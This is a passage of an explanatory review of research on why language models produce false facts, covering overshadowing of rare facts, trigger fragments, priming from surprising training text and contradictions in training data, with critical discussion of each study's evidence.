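The law is better read as a description of the middle of a curve that flattens at the top. The steps from 25:1 to 50:1 and from 50:1 to 100:1 are equal on a logarithmic scale, but for the Pythia model with one billion parameters, the first added 14 points and the second added 5. Mistral's result barely rose after 50:1.

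The same table contains some of the best evidence that common facts compete with rare ones. In the groups Zhang and colleagues describe, the ratio rises because common statements are added, while the rare statement still appears only once. A model that had learned nothing from the rare statement would give the common answer at least 91% of the time at 10:1, since ten of every eleven statements support it. All nine models stayed well below that, so the distinguishing wording affected their answers. At 100:1 the effect had almost disappeared in several of them, although they had been trained on the rare statement just as often, so the number of times it was mentioned cannot alone explain the change. The result doesn't show whether the fact was still in the weights or whether training on so many rival statements had kept the model from storing it.

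The evidence on model size is weaker. Among the Pythia models, which share a design and training data, the average rate barely changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the apparent rise comes from comparing across model families. Phi-2 did worse than the largest Pythia model, though both have the same number of parameters. Families differ in their earlier training and in how they split text into tokens. The researchers drew the random tokens from Pythia's vocabulary, so other models may have split the same strings into more tokens, which would also change the relative length.

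Random tokens also have no associations outside the experiment's statements. "Singer" appears in many sentences that link it to particular people, so it should narrow down the answer far more than a random token would, even though each counts as one token in $L$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the popularity of facts in real text remains an open problem. Without such a measure, nobody can use the law to forecast a commercial chatbot's errors.

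The description of the 2025 training runs is also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues write that they trained the models from scratch, but their appendix refers to fine-tuning on the synthetic data. Unlike a model trained from scratch, a fine-tuned model has earlier knowledge that can interfere with the results. They also give the amount of data as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another. The 2024 study did no pretraining, which the group listed among its limitations.

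### The check against real training text

To test this on real text, the group used Olmo and its open training corpus, Dolma. They asked the seven-billion-parameter version questions with two conditions, such as "Tell me some outstanding female AI scientists", and counted how often the relevant combinations appeared in Dolma. Olmo's answer to that question included a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the model listed footballers when asked for male nurses.

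In each of the five cases they present, Olmo failed to meet the condition with fewer mentions. The ratio of mentions was about 22 to 1 in the case about nurses, but only 1.6 to 1 for a question about who was *not* a physicist known for the theory of relativity, which Olmo answered with Albert Einstein. Either a ratio that small is enough to cause the error, in which case the effect must be very common in real text, or negation must cause errors of its own.

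Five questions chosen as examples of failure cannot establish a relationship between frequency and error. That would require a larger sample that includes cases in which Olmo met both conditions. The counts are also doubtful. For AI scientists, Zhang and colleagues report 431 mentions for men and none for women, yet Olmo's answer also included Fei-Fei Li, who is a woman and an AI scientist, so the model had evidently learned something that the search missed. If the count of zero were right, there would be no rarer knowledge to override, and the error would be due to missing facts.

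With commercial models, the researchers could change only the length of the question. They told GPT-4o that someone puts a dead cat into Schrödinger's box, from the thought experiment in which a cat has an even chance of surviving, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened. The model answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length and still called the cat dead, it answered 50%. This fits the prediction about relative length, but the longer version also added familiar details of the thought experiment, such as the radioactive material, which made the question more similar to the well-known one.

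### Why a common fact would suppress a rare one

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to compression. A network cannot keep every statement apart, so it stores what similar statements have in common, and a short or rare piece of distinguishing wording leaves only a faint trace. Its probabilities for the full question then drift towards those for the shared wording alone:

$$p(y \mid X_{\text{share}} \odot x_b) \approx p(y \mid X_{\text{share}}).$$

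A practical test is to delete "singer" from the question. If the model's probabilities hardly change, the word was not constraining the answer as it should. The group's decoding method, CoDA, uses the same comparison to correct answers. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for the competition in the network's attention heads.

The researchers also offer a theoretical argument, based on how well a model generalises from the common statements. Let $E_{\text{new}}$ be the model's expected loss on new statements of the common kind and $E_{\text{train}}$ its loss on the $m$ common statements in the training data. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

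$$E_{\text{new}} \ \lesssim\ E_{\text{train}} + 2\mu\,\mathfrak{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The quantity $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how easily the model could fit random answers, and $\mu$ shrinks as the relative length grows. The last term shrinks as the number of common statements grows. For $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.39 with ten statements and 0.039 with a thousand. Adding common statements or lengthening the shared wording therefore improves the guarantee for the common pattern. In the experiments, both changes also raised the error rate on rare facts.

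But the bound covers only new statements of the common kind, so it does not apply to a question about Wennmark. It includes neither the number of rare statements nor the model's loss on them. A model could satisfy the bound and still answer "Lund" about Wennmark, because learning a rule well does not prevent it from also learning the exception. The claim that the rule spreads to the exception is an inference from the matching trends. The derivation also assumes that the model's probabilities late in training approach the frequencies in the data, and it specifies only the direction in which $\mu$ changes with length.

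A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides better support, because it changed a suspected cause and observed the effect. The researchers measured how much different training examples pushed the weights in the same direction, a sign that a network is learning a general pattern. Hallucination rates were higher where the examples agreed more. When the researchers increased weight decay, a training setting that pulls all weights towards zero and usually improves generalisation, both the agreement and the hallucination rate rose. However, weight decay could also erase a fact that appears only once in the data, so the rare fact may have been lost rather than suppressed.

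### Fragments of text as triggers

In the North Korean example, a reader can easily see which words drove the answer. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search for such words and a broader theory in which overshadowing is one case. Both use subsequences, which are tokens that appear in a given order in the text but not necessarily next to each other.

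In one of their examples, a model continues a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model writes "Elton John", who was not born there. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes the model even more likely to write "Elton John", because he composed songs for that film. Mentioning the film is enough to strengthen the association, even though the sentence gives no information about who the singer is and denies a connection with the film.

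Sun and colleagues measure how strongly an input fragment $\tilde{s}$ goes with an output fragment $\tilde{o}$ by

$$\Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}) = \log\frac{\Pr(\tilde{o}\text{ in output} \mid \tilde{s}\text{ in input})}{\Pr(\tilde{o}\text{ in output})}.$$

If a model writes "Elton John" in one output out of 1,000 overall but in one out of 50 when the input contains "Lion King", then $\Psi$ is $\log 20$, or about 3. If the fragments act independently, these values add up:

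$$\log \Pr(\tilde{o}\text{ in output} \mid \text{input}) = \sum_{\tilde{s}\,\text{in input}} \Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}) + \log \Pr(\tilde{o}\text{ in output}).$$

When the false and the true answer are about equally common overall, the model therefore favours the one with the larger sum.

This distinguishes two kinds of error. In overshadowing, some fragment is much more strongly associated with the false answer than any fragment is with the true one. If the fact is missing, no fragment is strongly associated with either answer, and the output depends on chance in sampling. Sun and colleagues offer this classification as an intuition, without proof. It also assumes that fragments are independent, which is doubtful for ordinary language, where "New York" and "singer" together suggest people whom neither suggests alone.

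Their theory of training addresses the rare association directly, which the bound of Zhang and colleagues does not. For a simplified network, they derive a ceiling on how strongly training can adjust the link between a fragment and the next token $y$:

$$\text{adjustment} \ \le\ C \cdot \Pr(\tilde{s}) \cdot \bigl|\hat{p}(y \mid \tilde{s}) - p(y \mid \tilde{s})\bigr|.$$

Here $C$ depends on the size of the weights, $\Pr(\tilde{s})$ is how often the fragment appears in the training data, and the last factor is the gap between the model's average prediction after the fragment and the true frequency. With equal gaps, a fragment that appears a hundred times as often has a ceiling a hundred times as high. So the model can learn "Swedish chemist … studied at Uppsala" early, while its link between Wennmark and Lund barely changes. In this account, though, the rare association is weak because training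 barely strengthened it. The theory therefore falls between the two views, since such a fact is partly missing and also easy to override.

Sun and colleagues look for the trigger of a given error by replacing parts of the prompt with similar tokens hundreds of times and finding the fragment that most often appears with the false output. They then keep this fragment, fill the rest of the prompt with other text and check whether the error returns. Their prompts covered several kinds of task, including biographies and scientific references. When half of the original tokens were kept, the error returned 47% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 20% for the best of the standard methods for finding influential words. Their method's rate was still above 20% when random tokens made up three quarters of the prompt.

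In one example, the researchers gave GPT-4o the web address of a paper and asked for a summary. It described a different paper, the famous one that introduced the Adam optimiser. It named the same paper when they surrounded a similar address with gibberish, and when they put one after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. Part of the address was enough to make the model name the Adam paper, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

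Sun and colleagues also compared these triggers with Dolma's roughly 400 million documents. For Olmo's errors, they calculated how often documents containing the trigger also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. This evidence is much broader than five hand-picked questions, and it links the wrong answers to patterns in the training text. But it doesn't show that Olmo had also learned the right answers, and some of the tasks, such as testing whether a number is prime, don't depend on recalling a fact.

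### Valid and false inferences from the same mechanism

A model may learn a pattern from very few examples. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the same process leads a model to draw both sensible and false conclusions from new facts. Suppose the training data include the facts that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. A model may conclude that Raul speaks French, which is reasonable. If the data instead include the fact that Alice codes in Java, the model may conclude that Raul does too. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the facts behind the conclusion are in the training data and not in the prompt.

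Huang and colleagues tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They invented 100 people in five groups of 20 and gave everyone in a group the same first fact, such as a country of birth. For four people in each group, the training data also included a second fact, such as a programming language. The researchers then asked each model about the second fact for the other 16 people in each group and ranked ten candidate answers by the model's probability. A rank of 0 means the group's answer was the most probable.

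When the two facts had a real connection, as cities and languages do, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 in all five models. The researchers also tried four arbitrary pairings, including professions with disliked colours and cities with the wrong languages. The average rank was below 1 in ten of the 20 combinations of model and pairing. In OLMo 7B, for instance, the average rank was 0.15 for countries and programming languages.

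A model that had learned only that the answer must be one of five programming languages would have an average rank of 2. Three of the 20 combinations were no better than that, two of them from Qwen 2 7B, and several others were only slightly better. The researchers also tried six learning rates for each combination and reported the one with the strongest effect. Models can therefore learn an arbitrary association from four examples, but they don't always. Real associations from pretraining may interfere, since Qwen did worst when the new data paired cities with the wrong languages.

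The effect also appeared with real names. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from PopQA and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. Half of the people had both facts in the training data. For the rest, the sport paired with their birthplace had an average rank between 0.68 and 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a proof about a very small network with a single attention layer. Two of its matrices, called output and value, together determine how much a name or a relation adds to the score of each answer. Many settings of these matrices fit the training data perfectly, but gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards the one in which their product has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). This favours a product that describes many people with a few shared patterns. Since Alice and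 Raul have the same city, treating them alike in other respects gives a smaller norm than describing each one separately.

The proof gives a minimum for how far the group's answer outscores any rival for a person such as Raul:

$$\text{margin} \ \ge\ \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\ 1\right\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of people in the group with both facts in the training data and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number with only the first. With four and 16, the minimum is 0.5, compared with at least 1 for facts that the network did read. The minimum is above zero even with a single example, and nothing in it depends on whether the two facts have a real connection. If the researchers merged the two matrices into one before training, the network fitted the training data just as well but gave all the possible second facts equal scores. So the false inference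 comes from the way the network learns, rather than from what it is able to represent.

The proof assumes a fixed attention pattern and covers one layer, so it is only suggestive for large models. It also concerns a different situation from overshadowing, because the training data never include Raul's programming language and so contain no rarer fact for the pattern to override. The result explains how a model could answer "Uppsala" for a Swedish chemist whose university it has never read about. If the model has read that Wennmark went to Lund, its training data contradict the pattern, and the theorem does not cover that case.

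### New facts that spread to other questions

A single unusual text can also change a model's answers about other subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a model on an invented passage about hurricanes in which people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model mentioned vermilion when describing sand, human skin and polluted water. It wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but "can also be vermilion".

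The team call this priming, after the effect in psychology. They wrote 1,320 passages with the help of Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranging from plain truths to scrambled words. Each passage contained one of 12 keywords, all of them names of colours, places, jobs or foods. They inserted one passage at a time into a model's training, then measured the keyword's probability after unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The priming score is the average ratio of the probability after training to the probability before it:

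$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}\right].$$

For example, if the probability of "vermilion" after the opening about sand rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, the ratio for that opening is 1,000. The keyword can therefore be an unlikely answer even when the score is high, although the team confirmed that models produced it more often.

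The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its passage. The keyword tended to spread to other questions if the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and hardly spread above that level. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a passage, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce the pattern. The spread was much weaker on other themes, so learning about vermilion had little effect on answers about countries. It was also weaker when the passage was placed in the prompt instead of being used to train the model.

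To test whether surprise causes the spread, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 passages that had primed most strongly, adding intermediate descriptions that led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about half in the other two models, while the models still learned the original passage. A further experiment showed that learning a fact and spreading it are partly separate. When the team discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes, PaLM 2 retained most of what it had learned from the passage, but its median priming score fell by 96%.

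The team could not explain how priming works. Surprising texts may require larger changes to the weights, which then affect other answers. In PaLM 2, passages that the model memorised faster affected other answers more, but Llama and Gemma showed no such link.

Priming is the opposite of overshadowing, because a rare and recent statement displaces answers that have far more support in the training text, such as the usual colour of sand. Relative popularity therefore cannot be the only factor that determines which association a model produces, since the order of training and how surprising a new text is also matter. Zhang and colleagues mixed common and rare statements in the same training run, so their experiments would not have revealed an effect of recency. After developers update a chatbot with new facts, a false answer may come from the newest text as well as from the most common pattern.

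## The view that contradictions in the training data cause the errors

Overshadowing can produce a false answer even when every statement in the training text is true. But web text contains many false statements, often alongside the true ones. Wennmark's obituary gives Lund as her university, while a biographical dictionary and the websites that copied it give Uppsala. The third view is that a model names the wrong university because it has learned the wrong version, or has learned both and outputs the wrong one.

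On this view, "Uppsala" comes from false statements about Wennmark herself, whereas in overshadowing it comes from true statements about other chemists. Removing the dictionary entry and its copies from the training text should correct the model's answer if this view is right, but should make little difference if the cause is overshadowing.

### Conflict in memory and conflict with a document

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) describes intra-memory conflict by both its cause, inconsistent information in the weights, and its symptom, different answers to similar questions. But a model that never learned where Wennmark studied may also answer inconsistently, guessing Uppsala for one wording of the question and Stockholm for another. A model with inconsistent information in its weights can still answer consistently if one version is so much stronger that the model gives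 it every time.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds of conflict, both involving supplied documents. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives an example in which a document names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services, a job he took over in June 2024, but the model learned that Andy Jassy holds it. In an inter-context conflict, the supplied documents contradict each other.

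A model can compare two documents in its prompt because its attention layers have access to the full text of both. In training, it processes the obituary and the dictionary at different times, and afterwards only their effects on the weights remain. Findings about documents in a prompt may therefore not apply to what a model learned in training. For instance, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models contradictory documents and found that they favoured information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse this preference. Testing whether source and repetition have the same effects in training would require experiments that put the contradiction into the training data.

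### Where contradictory statements come from

Contradictions are common on the web. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google brought up conflicting evidence. That figure describes search results, so the share in training text could be higher or lower.

Some contradictions arise because the world changes. Pages that name Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services were correct when written, and they stay online after he has left the post. Others arise because people dispute the facts and each side publishes its own version. Plain errors also cause contradictions. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that web collections such as Common Crawl, a common source of training text, mix reliable pages with misinformation and rumours.

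*ConflictBank* (2024) adds words with several meanings as another source of conflict, since they can make two true statements conflict. George Washington was the first president of the United States, and another George Washington, born in 1907, played jazz trombone. A model that doesn't distinguish the two men has incompatible facts under one name. The compilers of the biographical dictionary made the same mistake with Wennmark and her namesake.

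Training text may repeat a popular misconception more often than the truth. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called the resulting answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely to occur in the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

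The best model tested in TruthfulQA, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each model family, larger models were generally less truthful. These larger models did better than smaller ones on ordinary trivia questions in the same format, so the format alone doesn't explain their lower truthfulness.

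The test was designed to be hard for GPT-3. For the first 437 questions, Lin and colleagues discarded any that the largest version consistently answered correctly, then used what they had learned to write 380 more. The scores are also five years old and come from models with little or no training in how to answer users. But the result illustrates an important difference between the explanations. Learning to predict the training text better should reduce errors that come from not having learned enough, but it makes a model more likely to repeat falsehoods that the text itself repeats.

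### Style as a tie-breaker

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether the style of a text affects which version of a fact a model favours when two conflicting versions appear equally often. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two sets of details, with a different birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer in each set. For each person, they wrote five biographies from one set in one style, such as a newspaper's, and five from the other set in another style, such as a novel's. Then they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the biographies.

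Afterwards they compared the probabilities that the model gave to pairs of short statements, one from each version. The preference score for style $A$ over style $B$ is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the statement $s_A$ was more probable than its rival $s_B$:

$$\Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[p(s_A) > p(s_B)\bigr].$$

A score of 50% means style made no difference. Newspaper style scored 63.9% against novels and 60.7% against social media. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and neither had an advantage when the two were compared directly. Text with correct spelling scored 59.5% against text with many misspellings. Newspapers still beat novels when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply favouring the version whose style matched the test statement.

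The results behind these averages vary widely by kind of fact. Newspapers scored 80.1% against novels on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. Excluding birth dates lowers the newspapers' average to 59.9% and the average for correct spelling to 55.7%. On a person's subject of study, misspelled text scored slightly higher than correctly spelled text. Style therefore had a modest effect on most facts, including universities, where newspapers scored 62.6%.

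The effect of style appears to grow with model size. In the Pythia family, the score for newspapers against social media rose as the models got larger, though Li and colleagues tested only this pair of styles across model sizes. They also found preferences for newspapers and for correct spelling in Pythia 6.9B and two Chinese models. Newspapers scored 77.3% against social media in Pythia 6.9B and 57.2% in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

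### Sources that agree with the majority

When training texts contradict each other, the model might favour newspaper text because formal text is easier to learn. Llama 2 did learn newspaper and scientific text faster when Li and colleagues trained it on one style at a time, without any contradictions. But they suspected that the model favoured newspaper text because it had learned in pretraining that statements in formal text tend to agree with the rest of the data.

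To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, whose names meant nothing to the model. For some of the invented people, the training data contained a biography from a group A newspaper, a contradictory one from a group B newspaper, and several more without a source. They varied how many of the unsourced biographies agreed with each newspaper's version. For the remaining people, the data contained only the two contradictory biographies, so neither version was in the majority.

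When the unsourced biographies were evenly split between the two groups' versions, the model had almost no preference between them. When most of the biographies agreed with group A, the model also favoured group A's version of people for whom neither version had a majority, and this preference strengthened as the majority grew. The model had learned which source tended to agree with other text and applied this to new cases. The result was similar when all the biographies came from one newspaper and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, distinguished the two groups.

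The researchers then used the same method on the original styles. The preference for newspapers disappeared when they added unsourced biographies that supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when nine in ten supported the novels. This is difficult to explain if models prefer formal text only because it is easier to learn. The result doesn't prove that the original preference came from agreement in the pretraining data, because the researchers changed only the fine-tuning data and all the biographies were synthetic.

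Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect when the evidence about sources came before the new facts. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about the aliases. They also included statements of who each alias stood for, and tagged each statement with one of two random strings, depending on whether it agreed with the answers.

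In a second round of training, the model received statements about new aliases without any questions or answers. It later answered questions about these aliases better if their statements had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew in larger ones.

The same tendency can spread errors. In a variant where the first tag was usually but not always right, the model absorbed false statements with that tag more than true statements with the other one. By analogy, a mistake in a usually accurate biographical dictionary could do more damage than a mistake on a careless website. However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain this result, which does not fit the pattern.

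### Facts that change or divide opinion

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for intra-memory conflict in facts about the real world. They couldn't search the models' training text for contradictions, so they used editing histories. They counted a fact as changing if its entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, had more than one edit, and as stable if it had none. They took disputed facts from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, using wording that editors had changed and then changed back.

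They asked three open models of about seven billion parameters each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. If there were $V$ groups and the model gave group $g_v$ the probability $p(g_v \mid x)$ after question $x$, its uncertainty was

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p(g_v \mid x).$$

They then gave the model a Wikipedia passage, either unchanged or with the answer replaced by a similar one, and recorded how often the model switched to the passage's answer.

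| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, stable facts | 17.71 | 11.49 | 10.43 |
| Uncertainty, changing facts | 17.35 | 11.74 | 11.09 |
| Uncertainty, disputed facts | 18.97 | 12.42 | 10.40 |
| Switched to the passage's answer, stable facts | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Switched, changing facts | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Switched, disputed facts | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models have more intra-memory conflict about changing and disputed facts than about stable ones. The uncertainty scores only partly support this. They were higher than for stable facts in four of the six comparisons, but Llama 2's score was lower for changing facts, and Qwen2's was marginally lower for disputed ones. The scores are also only a rough measure of disagreement between answers. If they use natural logarithms, a score of 17 implies a typical group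 probability of about four in 100 million, so the scores must also depend heavily on how long or unusually worded the answers were.

The second result is more consistent. All three models switched less often on changing and disputed facts than on stable ones, though the difference for disputed facts in Qwen2 was only two percentage points. Among the changing facts, Llama 2's answers shifted less after it read the passage if the fact had been edited more often, with a correlation of −0.27. The size of the shift had a correlation of 0.10 with the subject's popularity and practically zero with the model's initial uncertainty. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025), one of the researchers on the project, calls a fact's changeability the most consistent sign that a model will resist correction.

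Whether contradictions in memory cause the resistance is less clear. Without a passage, the models correctly answered only 9% to 13% of the questions about stable facts and 7% to 10% of those about changing facts. For most questions, they may not have learned even one firm version of the fact, let alone two conflicting ones. A Wikidata edit can also be a minor correction, and nobody checked whether the models had encountered both the old and the new version. If uncertainty came mainly from competing memories, and these made a fact hard to correct, uncertainty should also have predicted resistance, but it did not.

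Pham and colleagues avoided these problems by creating the contradictions themselves. They trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on invented biographies. A thousand people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as the person's university. They trained a second copy of the model on the same data without the contradictory biographies. When completing a sentence about one of these people, the second copy assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, while the first divided it between candidates. This difference emerged only in the last few layers of the network. Three other models showed the same pattern. Contradictory training text can therefore make a model uncertain about a fact it would otherwise learn well.

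### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Style and source can lead a model to favour the truth only if true statements tend to be better written or come from better sources. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed both clues to test whether training would still favour correct answers.

The main experiments used 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, they consistently followed a false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov trained small networks of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on each version.

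The usual test compares the right answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model assigns the right one a higher probability. When there are many possible wrong answers, this test makes the model look better than it is. Suppose that half of all web pages about Wennmark give the right university, Lund, and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies gives Lund a probability of 50% and each of the others 5%. It gets all ten comparisons right, although it gives Lund no more probability than Lund's share of the pages.

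In Krestnikov's data, each problem came with only one wrong solution. But a model that learns what kinds of error occur, without memorising which error belongs to which problem, will spread its probability over many wrong solutions and gain the same advantage. The remedy is to list every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and add up their probabilities. The aggregate share is the right solution's part of the total:

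$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k},$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model gives to the right solution and $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the probabilities that it gives to the $k$ wrong ones.

A model that copies the frequencies in the training text scores exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are. In the web-page example, Lund's share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. Li and colleagues' pairwise scores don't have this problem, because each of their invented people had only two versions of each fact.

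| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: aggregate share | Systematic false rules: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter network assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right solution when the errors were random, nine points more than copying would give. In the pairwise test, the advantage was 37 points. On a second dataset, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the largest network assigned almost the same share, 59.4%, to the right solution.

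The smaller networks might have slightly preferred the truth, even though their low shares seem to suggest that they favoured errors. A weak network gives some probability to solutions that never appeared in its training text, and the aggregate share counts this against the right answer. In a related experiment, a network with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% after training on data with no errors, whereas one with 86 million scored 99.7%.

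Even with four different random errors for each right solution, the largest network also gave the right solution a share of 36%, whereas copying the frequencies would have given it 20%. If the four errors had divided the remaining 64% equally, each would have had 16%.

### Errors that follow a rule

The right solution had no advantage over false solutions that followed the main systematic rules, whatever the size of the network. Its share was slightly under 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The right solution still had no advantage in networks with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

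When nothing favoured the truth, the more frequent rule usually won. In the smallest network, the systematic false rule won 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions in the training text followed it, and 90% when 80% did. The comparisons are fair because each problem had only one false solution.

In a similar test, Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and trained networks on an equal mix of altered and genuine paragraphs. Nothing in the training indicated which set of names was real, and the networks gave the genuine version of a new paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of cases.

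An earlier version of the paper explained the difference between random and systematic errors by compression. It argued that a network favours whatever it can store most compactly, and that correct mathematics takes less space than thousands of unrelated mistakes. The main evidence was that the correct solution won 47% of pairwise comparisons when the training data contained one false rule, but 79% when it contained two, mixed at random. However, the correct solution's aggregate share of the probability was almost the same with one rule (47.9%) as with two (47.8%). Its pairwise wins rose because the false probability was split between two answers, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the argument.

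Another test, which varied how many numbers a false rule required the network to store, also did not support the compression account. The simplest rule was the one exception to the main finding. It added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% in the largest network and 62.6% in the smallest. It is unclear why this systematic error did worse against the correct solution than the others did.

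A more useful distinction may be whether the network can predict which error will appear. In a further experiment, the wrong solution added one of ten fixed amounts to a product, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which one, a rule that a network can learn. In networks with 474 million parameters, the right solution's share on new problems was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. When the amount depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%.

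The right answer still held 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the false rule specified, so the low share does not mean that the networks had adopted the rule. They may have become worse at the arithmetic and spread their probability more widely. The two sets of training data also contained different problems, so one may have been easier to learn from. Krestnikov found the same contrast in networks of five sizes, up to 3.08 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one model.

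### From mathematics to facts about people

Even the largest of these networks is small by current standards, and the larger ones did not complete one full pass through their training data. None of them received the later training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

The correct solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so every correct example helps a network with the others, whereas nothing about Wennmark's name or profession implies that she studied at Lund. If the nine-point advantage arises because correct mathematics is predictable, it may vanish for biographical facts like hers. It could even become a disadvantage, because what a model has learned about Swedish chemists makes Uppsala the more predictable answer.

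On the other hand, falsehoods about the world often conflict with other things a model has learned, which could make them weaker than an isolated false rule. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the results of the false rules against other kinds of problem, the right solution won between 61% and 71% of comparisons, up from about half. This experiment used only the pairwise test, so it may overstate the improvement. A false date for Wennmark's degree might similarly conflict with her date of birth, but a false university conflicts with very little.

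Contradictions also can't account for every factual hallucination. A fact that appears only once in the training text has no conflicting version, though the single version may be wrong. Models make errors even after training on error-free text. Contradictions are a more plausible cause of errors about facts that many pages mention and some get wrong. Little research has examined how often contradictions cause such errors, and Pham and colleagues knew of only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict.

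### Which errors should persist

If contradictions do cause errors, the distribution of the false statements should matter more than their number. Suppose ten websites give the wrong university for Wennmark and five correctly give Lund. If the ten all name different universities, each wrong answer appears once and Lund appears five times. A model that outputs its most probable answer will output Lund, even if it has no tendency to favour the truth. If all ten copied Uppsala from the same dictionary, Uppsala appears twice as often as Lund, and the model will probably repeat the error. Krestnikov's largest networks showed a similar difference when they wrote out their own solutions to new problems, solving 52.8% after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on systematic ones.

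Scattered errors only partly cancel out. A chatbot that samples from its probabilities will sometimes give one of the ten wrong universities, and a long answer may combine details from several versions. People can also make the same error independently. Someone guessing where a Swedish chemist studied will probably choose Uppsala, while someone guessing a birthday has 365 dates to choose from. Mistakes about birthdays should therefore cancel out more fully than mistakes about universities.

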